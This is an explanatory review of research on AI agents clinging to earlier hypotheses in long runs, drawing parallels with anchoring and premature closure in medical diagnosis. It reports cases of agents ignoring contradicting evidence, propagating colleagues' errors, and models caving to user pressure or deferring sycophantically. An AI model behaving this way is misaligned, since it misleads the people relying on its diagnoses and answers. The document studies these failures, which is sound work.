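# Commitment to earlier outputs in long AI agent runs, and lessons from diagnostic error in medicine

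## What it means for an agent to be committed to an earlier output

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. Companies use agents for tasks such as repairing software and investigating outages. An agent usually forms a view of its problem within the first few steps and then has to revise it as results come in. An agent is committed to an earlier output when it holds to a hypothesis, answer or course of action more firmly than the evidence now warrants. Physicians can make a similar mistake by keeping an early diagnosis despite findings that contradict it, and medical researchers have spent decades studying how this happens and trying to prevent it.

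*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can diagnose and repair faults injected into live systems. In one problem, an invalid password is set on a running Valkey database, and a service that depends on the database crashes because it can no longer log in. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, because the containers had low memory limits. Yet they had seen a basic network check reach the database while the application's own connection failed, which fits a login problem and is hard to explain by exhausted memory. In one run the agent raised the password-setting command several times as a possible cause and still settled on memory. Clark and colleagues observed that once an agent had written down a candidate cause, it read later evidence in the repair phase as support for that cause and produced no competing hypotheses. They don't report how often this happened.

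### How earlier text returns at every step

Most agents run in a loop, which *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes as thought, action and observation. The model writes some reasoning, issues a tool call, receives the result, and starts again. The full record of these rounds, in order, is the trajectory. The model's parameters stay fixed during the run, so information carries over from one step to the next through the context, which is the text the model receives as input. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) explains that at step 10 the context holds the instructions, the task, the nine earlier rounds, and whatever the model has written so far in the current round.

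Suppose an agent investigating a crash writes at step 3 that the cause is probably low memory. Unless something removes that sentence, it stays in the input at later steps, as text alongside the logs. By step 40, the context may also contain a dozen remarks that build on it, perhaps none of which repeats "probably".

A hypothesis can also commit an agent less directly, by determining which file it opens next and therefore which evidence it sees. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measures this by copying a run up to a given step and letting the agent continue from there many times. In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library. From step 5, where it was reading the relevant code, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the cause must lie in another component and searched for that component's file. From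 there, 0 of 32 succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but every continuation inherited the idea behind it, and that idea caused the failures.

### Five terms from medicine and psychology

Premature closure means accepting a conclusion before checking it adequately and no longer considering alternatives. *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, a list of reasoning errors in diagnosis, describes it with the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one case described a heavy drinker with pain in the upper abdomen and an irregular liver surface. He had cirrhosis, but his history also mentioned surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which could lead students to diagnose recurrent prostate cancer instead. When such a distracting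 detail came at the start of a case, students spent about 11% less time per word on the case, and their average accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The students were told to work fast, which may have enlarged the effect. Agents made a similar error in another SREGym problem, where the fault was a missing setting in a web shop's frontend. Two agents tried the problem repeatedly, and neither ever inspected the frontend. One had settled on a low memory limit elsewhere as the cause, and the other on the tracing system.

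Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information or hypothesis one encounters. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives the example of doctors who send emergency patients home from the low-acuity area when they would have admitted the same patients from the high-acuity area. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows a coding agent through eight database incidents at a large company. In one incident, a process was deleting rows that another process was about to update. The agent announced that it had found a "smoking gun", but this was a real fault from weeks earlier that was unrelated to the current failure.

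Confirmation bias means seeking or favouring evidence that fits the current hypothesis. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, say that anchoring concerns how much weight the initial information gets, while confirmation bias concerns the search and interpretation that follow. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, give the example of a diabetic patient with a warm, red, painful leg. These signs fit a skin infection, but recent surgery and oral contraceptives would raise the possibility of a blood clot. A physician who asks only about the skin will not learn about either risk factor. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports a similar error in which an agent tests a service on the wrong port, causes a real connection failure, and may then count that failure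 as a symptom that supports its diagnosis.

Escalation of commitment, also called the sunk-cost effect, means investing more in a failing course of action because of what has already been invested. A physician would show it by ordering a third round of a treatment mainly because the patient had already endured two. A coding agent would show it by repeatedly patching a bad design because it had already written hundreds of lines around it. It is less clear whether models do this. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) had a model invest in one of two company divisions and later divide $20 million between them. When its first choice had done badly, the model gave that division only $4.65 million on average. In another scenario, the model played an executive whose career and stock options depended on a declining division, and it put about 69% of the money into that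 division. But the model had made no earlier investment of its own there, and the character it was playing had several motives to persist.

Diagnostic momentum occurs when a provisional diagnosis comes to be accepted as fact as it passes from one clinician to the next. *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* describes a patient whose treatment for a suspected autoimmune nerve disease, including high-dose steroids, continued while the diagnosis was still tentative. According to the report, later clinicians tend to trust such a label because a specialist wrote it. Teams of agents hand over work in much the same way. In an example from *AgentTrace* (2026), one agent misread a set of papers and reported that simpler networks were replacing attention, the core mechanism of transformer models. The next agent wrote that the field was moving away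 from attention, and the third wrote that transformers were "becoming obsolete".

These labels overlap in practice. The scheme that Riddell and colleagues use to classify agents' reasoning failures defines anchoring as fixing on one hypothesis early and neglecting alternatives, which covers most of premature closure. It has a separate code for failing to revise a claim that later evidence contradicts. Medicine has the same problem. Martínez and Martínez cite a study in which experts on diagnostic error frequently disagreed about which biases a given case contained. Two studies that both report "anchoring" may therefore have counted different things.

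### When holding on is justified

An agent that dropped its diagnosis at every odd log line would never finish. To call persistence excessive, one needs a standard for how much persistence the evidence supports, and Bayes' rule provides it. For a hypothesis H and new evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, use this rule as the yardstick in their change-of-mind experiments, where a model picks one of two latitudes for a city and then learns what another model, of stated accuracy, chose. Say the first model has confidence 0.75 in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time answers A. If B is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens with probability 0.3. If A is correct, the adviser is right, with probability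 0.7. The new confidence in B is therefore

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 / 0.400 = 0.56

The model should become much less confident but still keep its answer. With two options and one adviser, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its confidence. If a second, equally accurate adviser with independent errors also said A, the model's confidence in its answer would fall to 0.36, and it should switch. How often models keep their answers therefore means little unless we know how confident they were and how strong the evidence against those answers was.

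The same arithmetic shows how re-reading one's own text can mislead. Suppose the model finds its earlier "B" in the context and treats it as the word of one more independent adviser with 70% accuracy. Its confidence climbs from 0.75 to 0.875, although it has learned nothing. When the real adviser then says A, confidence falls back only to 0.75, where it should have fallen to 0.56. (There is a legitimate exception. If the evidence behind the earlier answer has since dropped out of the context, the answer is a trace of that evidence and deserves some weight.)

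In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but the direction of the update is often clear. In the Valkey case, a successful network check alongside a failed login is more likely with a wrong password than with a memory shortage, so confidence in the memory explanation should have gone down, whatever it was before. Bayes' rule does not determine when to stop investigating. A confidence of 0.56 may be enough to keep a hypothesis as the best current guess but not enough to justify changing a live system. Whether to make the change or test further depends on what another test would require and what harm a mistake would cause.

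Whether a conclusion later turns out to be wrong is a poor substitute for this standard. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) counts a commitment as premature if later evidence invalidates it, and by that measure 31.7% of the conclusions accepted by a standard research agent were premature. But if an agent accepted conclusions at a well-calibrated confidence of 0.7, about three in ten would turn out wrong. The figure alone therefore can't distinguish conclusions the agent accepted too early from those that were reasonable to accept but happened to be wrong.

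### Four claims that look alike

A run that ends with its early mistake intact can have several explanations, and they call for different evidence.

In the simplest sense, an agent is committed to an earlier output when it keeps a wrong hypothesis despite counter-evidence. Starting with a wrong hypothesis is not enough to show this. In the longest investigation that Pinto followed, into slow message delivery, the agent went through six wrong causes before it found the right one, and it dropped each one when the evidence contradicted it. For instance, it suspected a database query until a measurement showed that the query took 0.34 seconds per 100 rows, far too fast to explain the delay. Agreement between runs is not a reliable sign of commitment either, because Mehta and Datta found that agents' internal states could look just as settled on questions they got right as on questions they got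 confidently wrong.

A stronger claim is that the agent keeps the hypothesis because the hypothesis is its own. This claim concerns provenance, meaning whether the work is attributed to the model or to someone else. One effect of provenance is self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The Valkey runs cannot show whether provenance mattered, because the containers did have low memory limits, and an agent that had read the memory explanation in a colleague's note might have been just as reluctant to drop it. Testing the claim requires a comparison that changes the stated author while keeping the hypothesis and the evidence the same.

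Another claim is that agents hold on to earlier outputs more firmly as a run goes on. Recorded runs can appear to support this even when it is false. Suppose half of all wrong hypotheses are easy to refute, so that an agent drops each one with probability 0.5 at each step, and half are hard to refute, with probability 0.1. At the first step, the average chance of dropping a wrong hypothesis is 30%. After five steps, nearly all the easy ones are gone, and the average chance for those that remain is about 12%. The agents seem to grow more stubborn, although the chance of dropping any given hypothesis has stayed the same. Long runs are also partly the result of hard problems. A fair test therefore has to vary the length of the history while keeping the problem the same.

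Finally, errors may accumulate without any agent defending them. In another example from *AgentTrace*, a coding agent typed a single equals sign where Python needs two, a reviewing agent passed the code, and the program failed when a third agent ran it. A related effect is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors because its context contains its own earlier errors, even if it would correct any one of them when asked. One can tell accumulation from commitment by showing the agent clear counter-evidence. If it corrects the error at once, the problem was a failure to check, and a test suite might help more than an instruction to keep an open mind.

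### Why compare agents with physicians

Physicians work under conditions that resemble an agent run. They form hypotheses early. Hartigan and colleagues cite a study in which emergency physicians generated most of theirs before meeting the patient or within the first five minutes. Evidence then arrives piece by piece, which makes confirmation bias more likely, according to *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a study of simulated emergencies. Tests cost money and take time, and some carry risk. Pinto's agent had a similar constraint. To check a guess about the live database, it often had to release new software through a pipeline that took about twelve minutes.

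Missing information can also be mistaken for stubbornness in both settings. Al Essa and colleagues argue that a lack of knowledge makes physicians prone to bias, and that the effects disappear in those who know which findings distinguish similar diseases. Pinto's agent lacked access to some of the production data it needed in all five incidents where it had to diagnose conflicts between simultaneous processes. Pinto directed the agent in these incidents and then coded them alone, so the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere. Even so, it is a reason not to treat every persistent wrong diagnosis as a flaw in reasoning.

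Medicine has also tried remedies that, at least on paper, carry over to agents. A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule requiring a clinician to stop and consider alternatives at a set point. Checklists are either debiasing checklists, which contain questions about the reasoning process, or content checklists, which list specific diagnoses or causes to consider. Each of these can go into an agent's instructions almost word for word.

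The comparison between physicians and agents is weakest on memory. Researchers can easily erase a model's earlier answer from the text it sees, or run the same model on the same case 32 times, but they can do neither with a physician. Kumaran and colleagues recorded a model's confidence in its first answer and then replaced that answer with "xx" in the text the model saw next, a procedure they call "impossible in human participants". Abaskohi and colleagues' system records which plans and drafts depend on which conclusion, so that when a conclusion fails, the system can withdraw it and everything based on it. A model also has no licence or reputation to protect, although it has learned from text by people who do. Errors that share a name in medicine and AI may therefore have different causes, and a remedy that fails in a hospital may still work on an agent.

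Control over an agent's memory allows two kinds of review. In self-review, the agent checks its work within the context that produced it. In fresh-context review, a model sees the work but not the conversation behind it. A physician cannot get this much separation from a case they have already diagnosed. However, a new session can still inherit earlier conclusions. The agent that Pinto studied kept a folder of past decisions and refuted hypotheses to read in later sessions, so that it would not reopen settled questions. Such a folder saves time when the decisions are right, but it also passes any mistakes on to the new session.

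## Experiments on whether a model keeps an answer because it gave it

Researchers can rarely tell from a recorded run why an agent kept a hypothesis, because the agent's earlier words, the evidence and the difficulty of the problem all change together. Short experiments avoid this problem by keeping the question the same while researchers show the model an earlier answer, hide it or credit it to someone else.

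### Showing or hiding the first answer

In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a model first answered a question such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at latitude 16.8 or 25.3. In a second turn, it saw advice attributed to another model and gave a final answer, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was also blanked out, and the adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer to fit each condition. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

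Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and the averages imply that its second answer differed from a hidden first answer roughly 12% of the time.

Keeping an answer is reasonable when no new information has arrived, so the last comparison is not good evidence of stubbornness. When the first answer is hidden, the model answers afresh, and random sampling produces some differences. The model's confidence is better evidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured it as the probability the model gave to each answer letter, rescaled to match the model's actual accuracy. With the answer hidden and no advice, average confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. With the answer visible, it was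 0.21 too high. For a model that starts with a confidence of 0.75, a rise of that size would be justified only if an independent adviser with 89% accuracy had agreed with it.

Because "confidence" here is the probability of writing a certain letter, this measure can't distinguish a stronger belief from a tendency to repeat that letter. A further test addressed this by asking the model a trivial question, which of two two-digit numbers is even. The researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one and left it visible. The model dropped the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not copying blindly. However, it still kept an obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, averaged over all three kinds of advice.

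Another possible explanation is that anything written in the context outweighs what the model recalls from training. To check, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the context. The rates were 33.2% with the answer hidden and 17.2% with it visible, so the gap hardly changed.

### Crediting the answer to another model

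The most direct test of whether the answer's source matters kept the first answer but attributed it to another model of similar size. The gap between hiding and showing the first answer then disappeared, with the final answer differing from the first in 31.3% of cases when the first was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer only when the answer is its own.

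By Bayes' rule this is backwards, since only the other model's answer could be fresh evidence.

In the control, the researchers attributed the answer to another model and also said that model's accuracy was unknown. They never said this about the model's own answers in the main experiment, and it could reasonably be enough to make a reader ignore an answer. A cleaner control would state the same accuracy for both models or for neither. Until someone runs it, the result is good evidence that attribution can matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

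### How a model can be stubborn and pliable at once

The same model gave contrary advice far too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues worked out where Gemma switched when it could not see its first answer, which can be set beside the point where Bayes' rule justifies switching:

| Stated accuracy of the contrary adviser | Confidence below which switching is justified | Confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time |
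|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

So Gemma would often give up an answer it held with 0.7 confidence on the word of a coin toss. Over all accuracy levels, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. Agreeing advice moved it by about the right amount, which counts against confirmation bias, at least in this task. (With the answer visible, confidence was mostly above 0.9 already, so agreeing advice had little room to raise it.)

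The two errors can coexist because they respond to different parts of the text and push in opposite directions. Seeing its own answer raises the model's confidence in it, and hearing an objection lowers that confidence too much. In the earlier example, where a model is 0.75 confident and the contrary adviser has 70% accuracy, confidence should fall by 0.19, to 0.56. With its answer hidden, a fall 2.58 times as large takes it to 0.27, and it switches. With its answer visible, it gains 0.21 from seeing the answer and then loses twice the proper amount, the ratio that Kumaran and colleagues found in this condition:

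0.75 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.58

That result is nearly correct, although two mistakes produced it. The sum applies average effects to a single case, but the measured averages show a similar pattern. When the model could see its earlier answer and the adviser disagreed with it, Gemma 3 12B's final confidence was only 0.086 too high on average, and the larger Gemma 3 27B's was only 0.007 too high.

The balance differs in other models. GPT-4o gave way to contrary advice 83.8% of the time when its answer was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden, and its final confidence was 0.25 too low. OpenAI's o1-preview was closer to the Gemma models, giving way 36.2% of the time with its answer visible and 81.8% with it hidden, though it answered only 150 questions per condition. The same model may therefore appear pliable or stubborn depending on whether a study always challenges it or leaves it alone with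 its own answer.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences could explain the over-yielding, since people may reward a model for deferring to them, but they did not test this. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that models also yield under longer pressure. The researchers argued with models that had at first defended basic factual, mathematical or logical claims, and all the models they tried in autumn 2025 eventually gave in. Some newer models resisted appeals to their relationship with the user, which had worked on earlier models, and yielded only to further arguments. But the researchers kept adapting their prompts until something worked, so the study shows that these models can yield, not how often they would in ordinary use.

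### Investing again in a failing choice

Escalation of commitment needs a slightly different test, because the question is whether past investment leads to more investment. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which covered 30 biases in 20 models, included an early attempt. A model reads about a past decision and evidence that the decision should have gone the other way, then rates how strongly it intends to change course. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to an independent actor.

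GPT-4o scored 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the attribution made no difference. It would get this score if, for example, its intention to change were 44% for its own decisions and 50% for someone else's. Its score for anchoring was 0.60. Malberg and colleagues also tested whether telling a model it had already decided would make it treat fewer objections as relevant, and GPT-4o scored 0.00. In both the attribution test and the objections test, the model only read a statement about who had decided and had never made the decision itself.

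Barkett and colleagues had a model make the first choice itself. They adapted a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, in which people funded one of two company divisions, learned how it had done, and then funded again. Staw's participants were most likely to put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials of four variants on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Each variant scores escalation differently:

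| Variant | Measure of escalation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone (2,000 trials) | Dollars out of $20 million for the division funded first | A predecessor's choice, and divisions that did well | $4.65 million for its own failing choice, $5.18 million for an inherited one |
| Advising an executive (2,000) | Share of runs supporting escalation | Two different plans, after good or bad results | 0% when the executive proposed reinvesting after bad results |
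| Two models deliberating (500) | Share of runs classed as escalating | Peers against a decision-maker with an adviser, after bad results only | 99.2% for peers, 46.2% for the hierarchy |
| Role-played executive (2,000) | Share of $50 million for the failing division | An even split | 68.95% |

The first variant has the best comparison. In it, the model gave slightly less money to its own failing choice than to an inherited one, the reverse of the human pattern, and never gave its own more than $8 million. The two versions were not perfectly matched, because only the model that had made the first choice was told that its job depended on good judgment. The prompts for the inherited version also kept dates from the period of the original case, 1967 and 1972, which could have helped the model recognise a famous experiment on escalation and choose the answer that looks rational.

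The overall figure of 26% in the advisory variant is hard to interpret. The model supposedly supported escalation in 85.8% of cases where the division had done well and the executive wanted to move the money elsewhere, which is not escalation in any usual sense. The 0% in the table is clearer and agrees with the first variant.

The result for pairs of models would matter most for agents, because developers often have several agents discuss a decision. Two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. They escalated in 249 of 251 runs as peers, and in 115 of 249 runs when one decided and the other advised. Barkett and colleagues do not give the cutoff at which a run counts as escalating. They also tested only failing divisions, so peers might have backed the earlier choice regardless of how it had performed.

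The reported averages are also inconsistent. The average share of money going to one division, Consumer Products, is 0.992 for peers and 0.462 for hierarchical pairs, exactly the same as the escalation rates. Those two figures average to about 0.73, but the reported overall average is 0.487. At least one of these numbers must be wrong. The gap between peers and hierarchies is large enough to justify repeating the experiment, but it is weak support for any general claim about teams of agents.

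In the last variant, o4-mini played an executive who had championed the failing division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was under added pressure from a divorce and a child's tuition. Barkett and colleagues compared the model's allocation with an even split, but they didn't measure what o4-mini would have given the same division without the backstory, and there is no reason to assume it would have been 50%. To tell how much the past support contributed, they would need a matched control that removed only the twenty years of support and kept the stock options, the divorce and the tuition.

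### Reflection that mostly confirms

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They often reach an answer partway through and then keep checking it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,427 such chains from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every point where a candidate answer appeared, and human raters judged about 94% of these marks correct. The researchers counted each stretch of text between consecutive candidate answers as a reflection.

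More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models spent 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens on reflection after the first candidate answer, and gained only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

The 2% is a share of all reflections, and most of those followed a correct first answer that left nothing to correct, so it is not the chance that a model corrects a mistake. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right on its first answer, and reflects six times on each problem. If it corrects 4 of its 20 errors, it has fixed a fifth of them, but only 4 of its 600 reflections, or 0.7%, are corrective.

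The accuracy figures that Kang and colleagues report allow a better estimate. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong gives the net proportion of errors repaired:

| Model | Math500 (easier) | AIME 2025 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38% | 2% |

If attachment to the first answer were the main obstacle, it is not obvious why the same model should overcome it so much more often on easy problems. Lack of ability explains this more simply: a model that cannot solve a hard problem will not solve it by checking. (Some of the Math500 repairs may only be changes of format, because its answers include fractions and expressions, while AIME answers are whole numbers.)

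Commitment could still play a part on the hard problems. Comparing reflection with a fresh start would test this. If a model that gets a problem wrong solves it 30% of the time on a new attempt but only 5% of the time by reflecting, its first answer is hindering it, whereas if both rates are 5%, the problem is too hard for it. Kang and colleagues had each model attempt every AIME problem 32 times, so their data could probably support this comparison, but they do not report it. They also found that two smaller models trained on examples full of successful corrections were no better at correcting themselves than models trained on examples with none. In both cases, a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time.

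A model can also repeat a mistake without defending it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to invent trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, without copying published ones. Only 59 of the first 256 questions met the rules. The models then had to explain each failure and write a replacement. About 85% of the replacements that also failed had the same kind of fault as the original. The models had already discarded the faulty question, so they were not holding on to it. They seem to have lacked what they needed to avoid the fault, and telling them to be less attached to their first attempt would probably not have helped.

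### Results from 2026

All these models are old for this field. GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024, and Gemma 3, o4-mini and the models in the reflection study date from 2025. Apparently no one has published a repeat on a 2026 model of either the experiment with shown and hidden answers or the one with pairs of investors.

The nearest test on newer models is *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which covers models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports sunk-cost effects of 3.6 to 15.0 points in six models, but provenance effects between −1.5 and +2.0 points in seven, none clearly different from zero. The widest margin of error is 5.2 points, so an effect as large as the 19-point gap in Gemma would have shown up if the two tasks measure the same thing. These results suggest that past investment may influence current models even when it makes little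 difference whose investment it was.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), however, found little or no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025, across different labels, subject areas and personas. The effect was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 1.9 points in the other three. Malberg's small score, Barkett's reversed pattern and this null result all come from short written scenarios, which may be a poor way to produce the effect.

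Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own earlier turn and measured how it shifted the model's answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is mainly a hobby. The two versions of each conversation differed by a single token. In all 22 open models tested, most of the shift depended on one direction in the model's internal activations, a pattern of numbers left by the first answer. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the shift.

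This does not amount to a general drive for consistency, because in one small model, changing only the system prompt reversed how the model used the pattern. Armstrong also wrote the first answers himself and varied their content but not their author, so the mechanism may respond to any answer in the conversation, whoever gave it.

### From two turns to a long run

These exchanges have a fixed length of a few turns, so they cannot show whether commitment grows as a run goes on. In the latitude test, the earlier output is a single letter without reasons. In a long run, the agent also explains its hypothesis and writes code that depends on it. The explanations could make the agent more committed to the hypothesis, or they could expose a gap in the reasoning that a single letter would hide.

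The latitude test also differs from agent runs in its counter-evidence, which comes from an adviser who names the opposite answer and has a stated accuracy. An agent more often has to notice for itself that a log line contradicts its hypothesis. If over-yielding is deference to whoever is speaking, a log line may not trigger it, and nothing would then offset the boost from the agent's own earlier words. That could explain why a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects but keeps a wrong diagnosis when the logs contradict it. One could test this by presenting the same fact once as a colleague's objection and once as tool output.

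Gemma also received the adviser's answer regardless of what it had said before, while an agent's hypothesis affects which evidence it sees, as in the matplotlib run. Changing a letter takes no extra work, but an agent that abandons its approach may have to redo an hour of work. Continuing can then be sensible even when the agent would not choose the same approach again, so a fair test of whether persistence is a mistake has to account for the extra work of switching.

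## Experiments that change the length and content of an agent's history

An agent's context is longer at step 100 of a run than at step 10, and it may also contain more errors and fruitless searches. Experimenters can separate the effects of length and content by writing the history themselves. They can add error-free steps to make it longer, or replace correct steps with incorrect ones of the same length.

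### How earlier errors lead to new ones

Long runs fail more often than short ones even if nothing builds up along the way. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes t steps without error with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to derive the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

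H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps. Most runs longer than that would fail even if the error rate per step stayed constant, so it is more useful to test whether that rate rises than to count failed runs.

Sinha and colleagues measured this on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and writes only the new total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on, even though each turn was scored only on its latest addition, so errors carried over from earlier turns did not count.

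To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was still below its starting level, which is an effect of length. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell further even though the history was the same length, an effect called self-conditioning.

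Increasing model size reduces the effect of a long history but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way. After a transcript full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

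Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before each answer, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In this mode, the model has had reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, and the system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. Step-by-step reasoning alone did not remove the effect in Gemma 3 models, which still got worse as the planted errors increased.

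Trimming the context also helped. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and it did better the fewer turns it saw. A shorter window leaves fewer old errors to imitate. But the method suits this task unusually well, because the next step needs only the latest total from the history. An agent investigating a crash may need a log line from step 3 to refute the theory it has formed by step 40. Asking models to recheck the total in each turn had mixed results. Gemma 3 improved at first and then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic errors during the check.

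### Repeating an error is different from defending it

In the running-total task, the wrong answers have nothing in common except being wrong. A slip at turn 12 gives the model no reason to look up the wrong number at turn 60, and the task never presents contrary evidence for the model to resist. By contrast, an agent fixed on a wrong hypothesis may take competent steps that would make sense if the hypothesis were true. Self-conditioning therefore shows that errors in the context can make a model less accurate, but not whether the model would hold on to a hypothesis.

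A third possibility is that the model simply carries an old value forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this with a ledger task on Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode. The model processed and numbered up to 400 records, one per message. Without intervention, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's own history by 10, after about 100 steps. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. The scoring rule of the running-total task would count all those later steps as correct, since each adds one to the number before it.

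When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually at the next step. It had been following the last number in view. A single reminder was less reliable. In a related experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before every message throughout the run and gave the correct count only once, just after the model's first miscount. In 5 of the 15 runs with a miscount, the model never recovered, and its next count after the reminder continued from its own wrong number. In 4 more, it recovered for at least five steps before going wrong again. So an error can outlast a correction even when no hypothesis is involved. The relapses are weaker evidence of this, because the irrelevant text could still cause new mistakes.

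The ledger also shows how a run can seem to get worse with length for an unrelated reason. The model had to flag records it had already seen, and its error rate on this task rose about sixfold after step 200. But records that repeat after 150 or 300 steps can only appear late in a run. Repeats after 5 or 40 steps appeared throughout, and the model missed 7 of 120 of these before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. The rise came partly from the long-distance repeats, which were harder, and partly from new records that the model wrongly flagged as repeats.

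Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. Their criteria included agents blaming the wrong cause because of their own earlier outputs, which is closer to commitment. The estimate therefore covers both problems and can't be used to measure how common either one is.

### Planting a dead end

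A test of commitment needs a history that favors a particular conclusion. Xiao and Yu built such histories for *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, so that models could not answer from memory. Each world had 19 to 29 documents of one or two sentences. The agent could run a search, which returned up to three results, or open a document in full.

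In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation, which Dagny Hollman headed. She left in 1951 to set up something new in Harrowgate, and a founding record names it as Cobalt Laboratories. A second trail starts from the organising committee and leads to a different company, unrelated to the question.

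Xiao and Yu planted 0, 2, 5 or 10 search steps along the second trail, formatted as the agent's own tool calls, and then asked the agent to continue. They counted a switch if at least one of the agent's new searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail. The planted steps did not count against the agent's 12 new tool calls, so saving calls was not a good reason to stay on the second trail.

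A ten-step history is also ten steps of extra text. For comparison, the agents therefore got a neutral history of the same shape, within 5% of the same length, made of searches about unrelated people and organisations. Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of trials with no history, 87% after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead end. The total fall divides into two parts:

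- Extra text: 100 − 87 = 13 points
- Dead-end content: 87 − 23.5 = 63.5 points

Length alone thus accounts for about a sixth of the 76.5-point fall.

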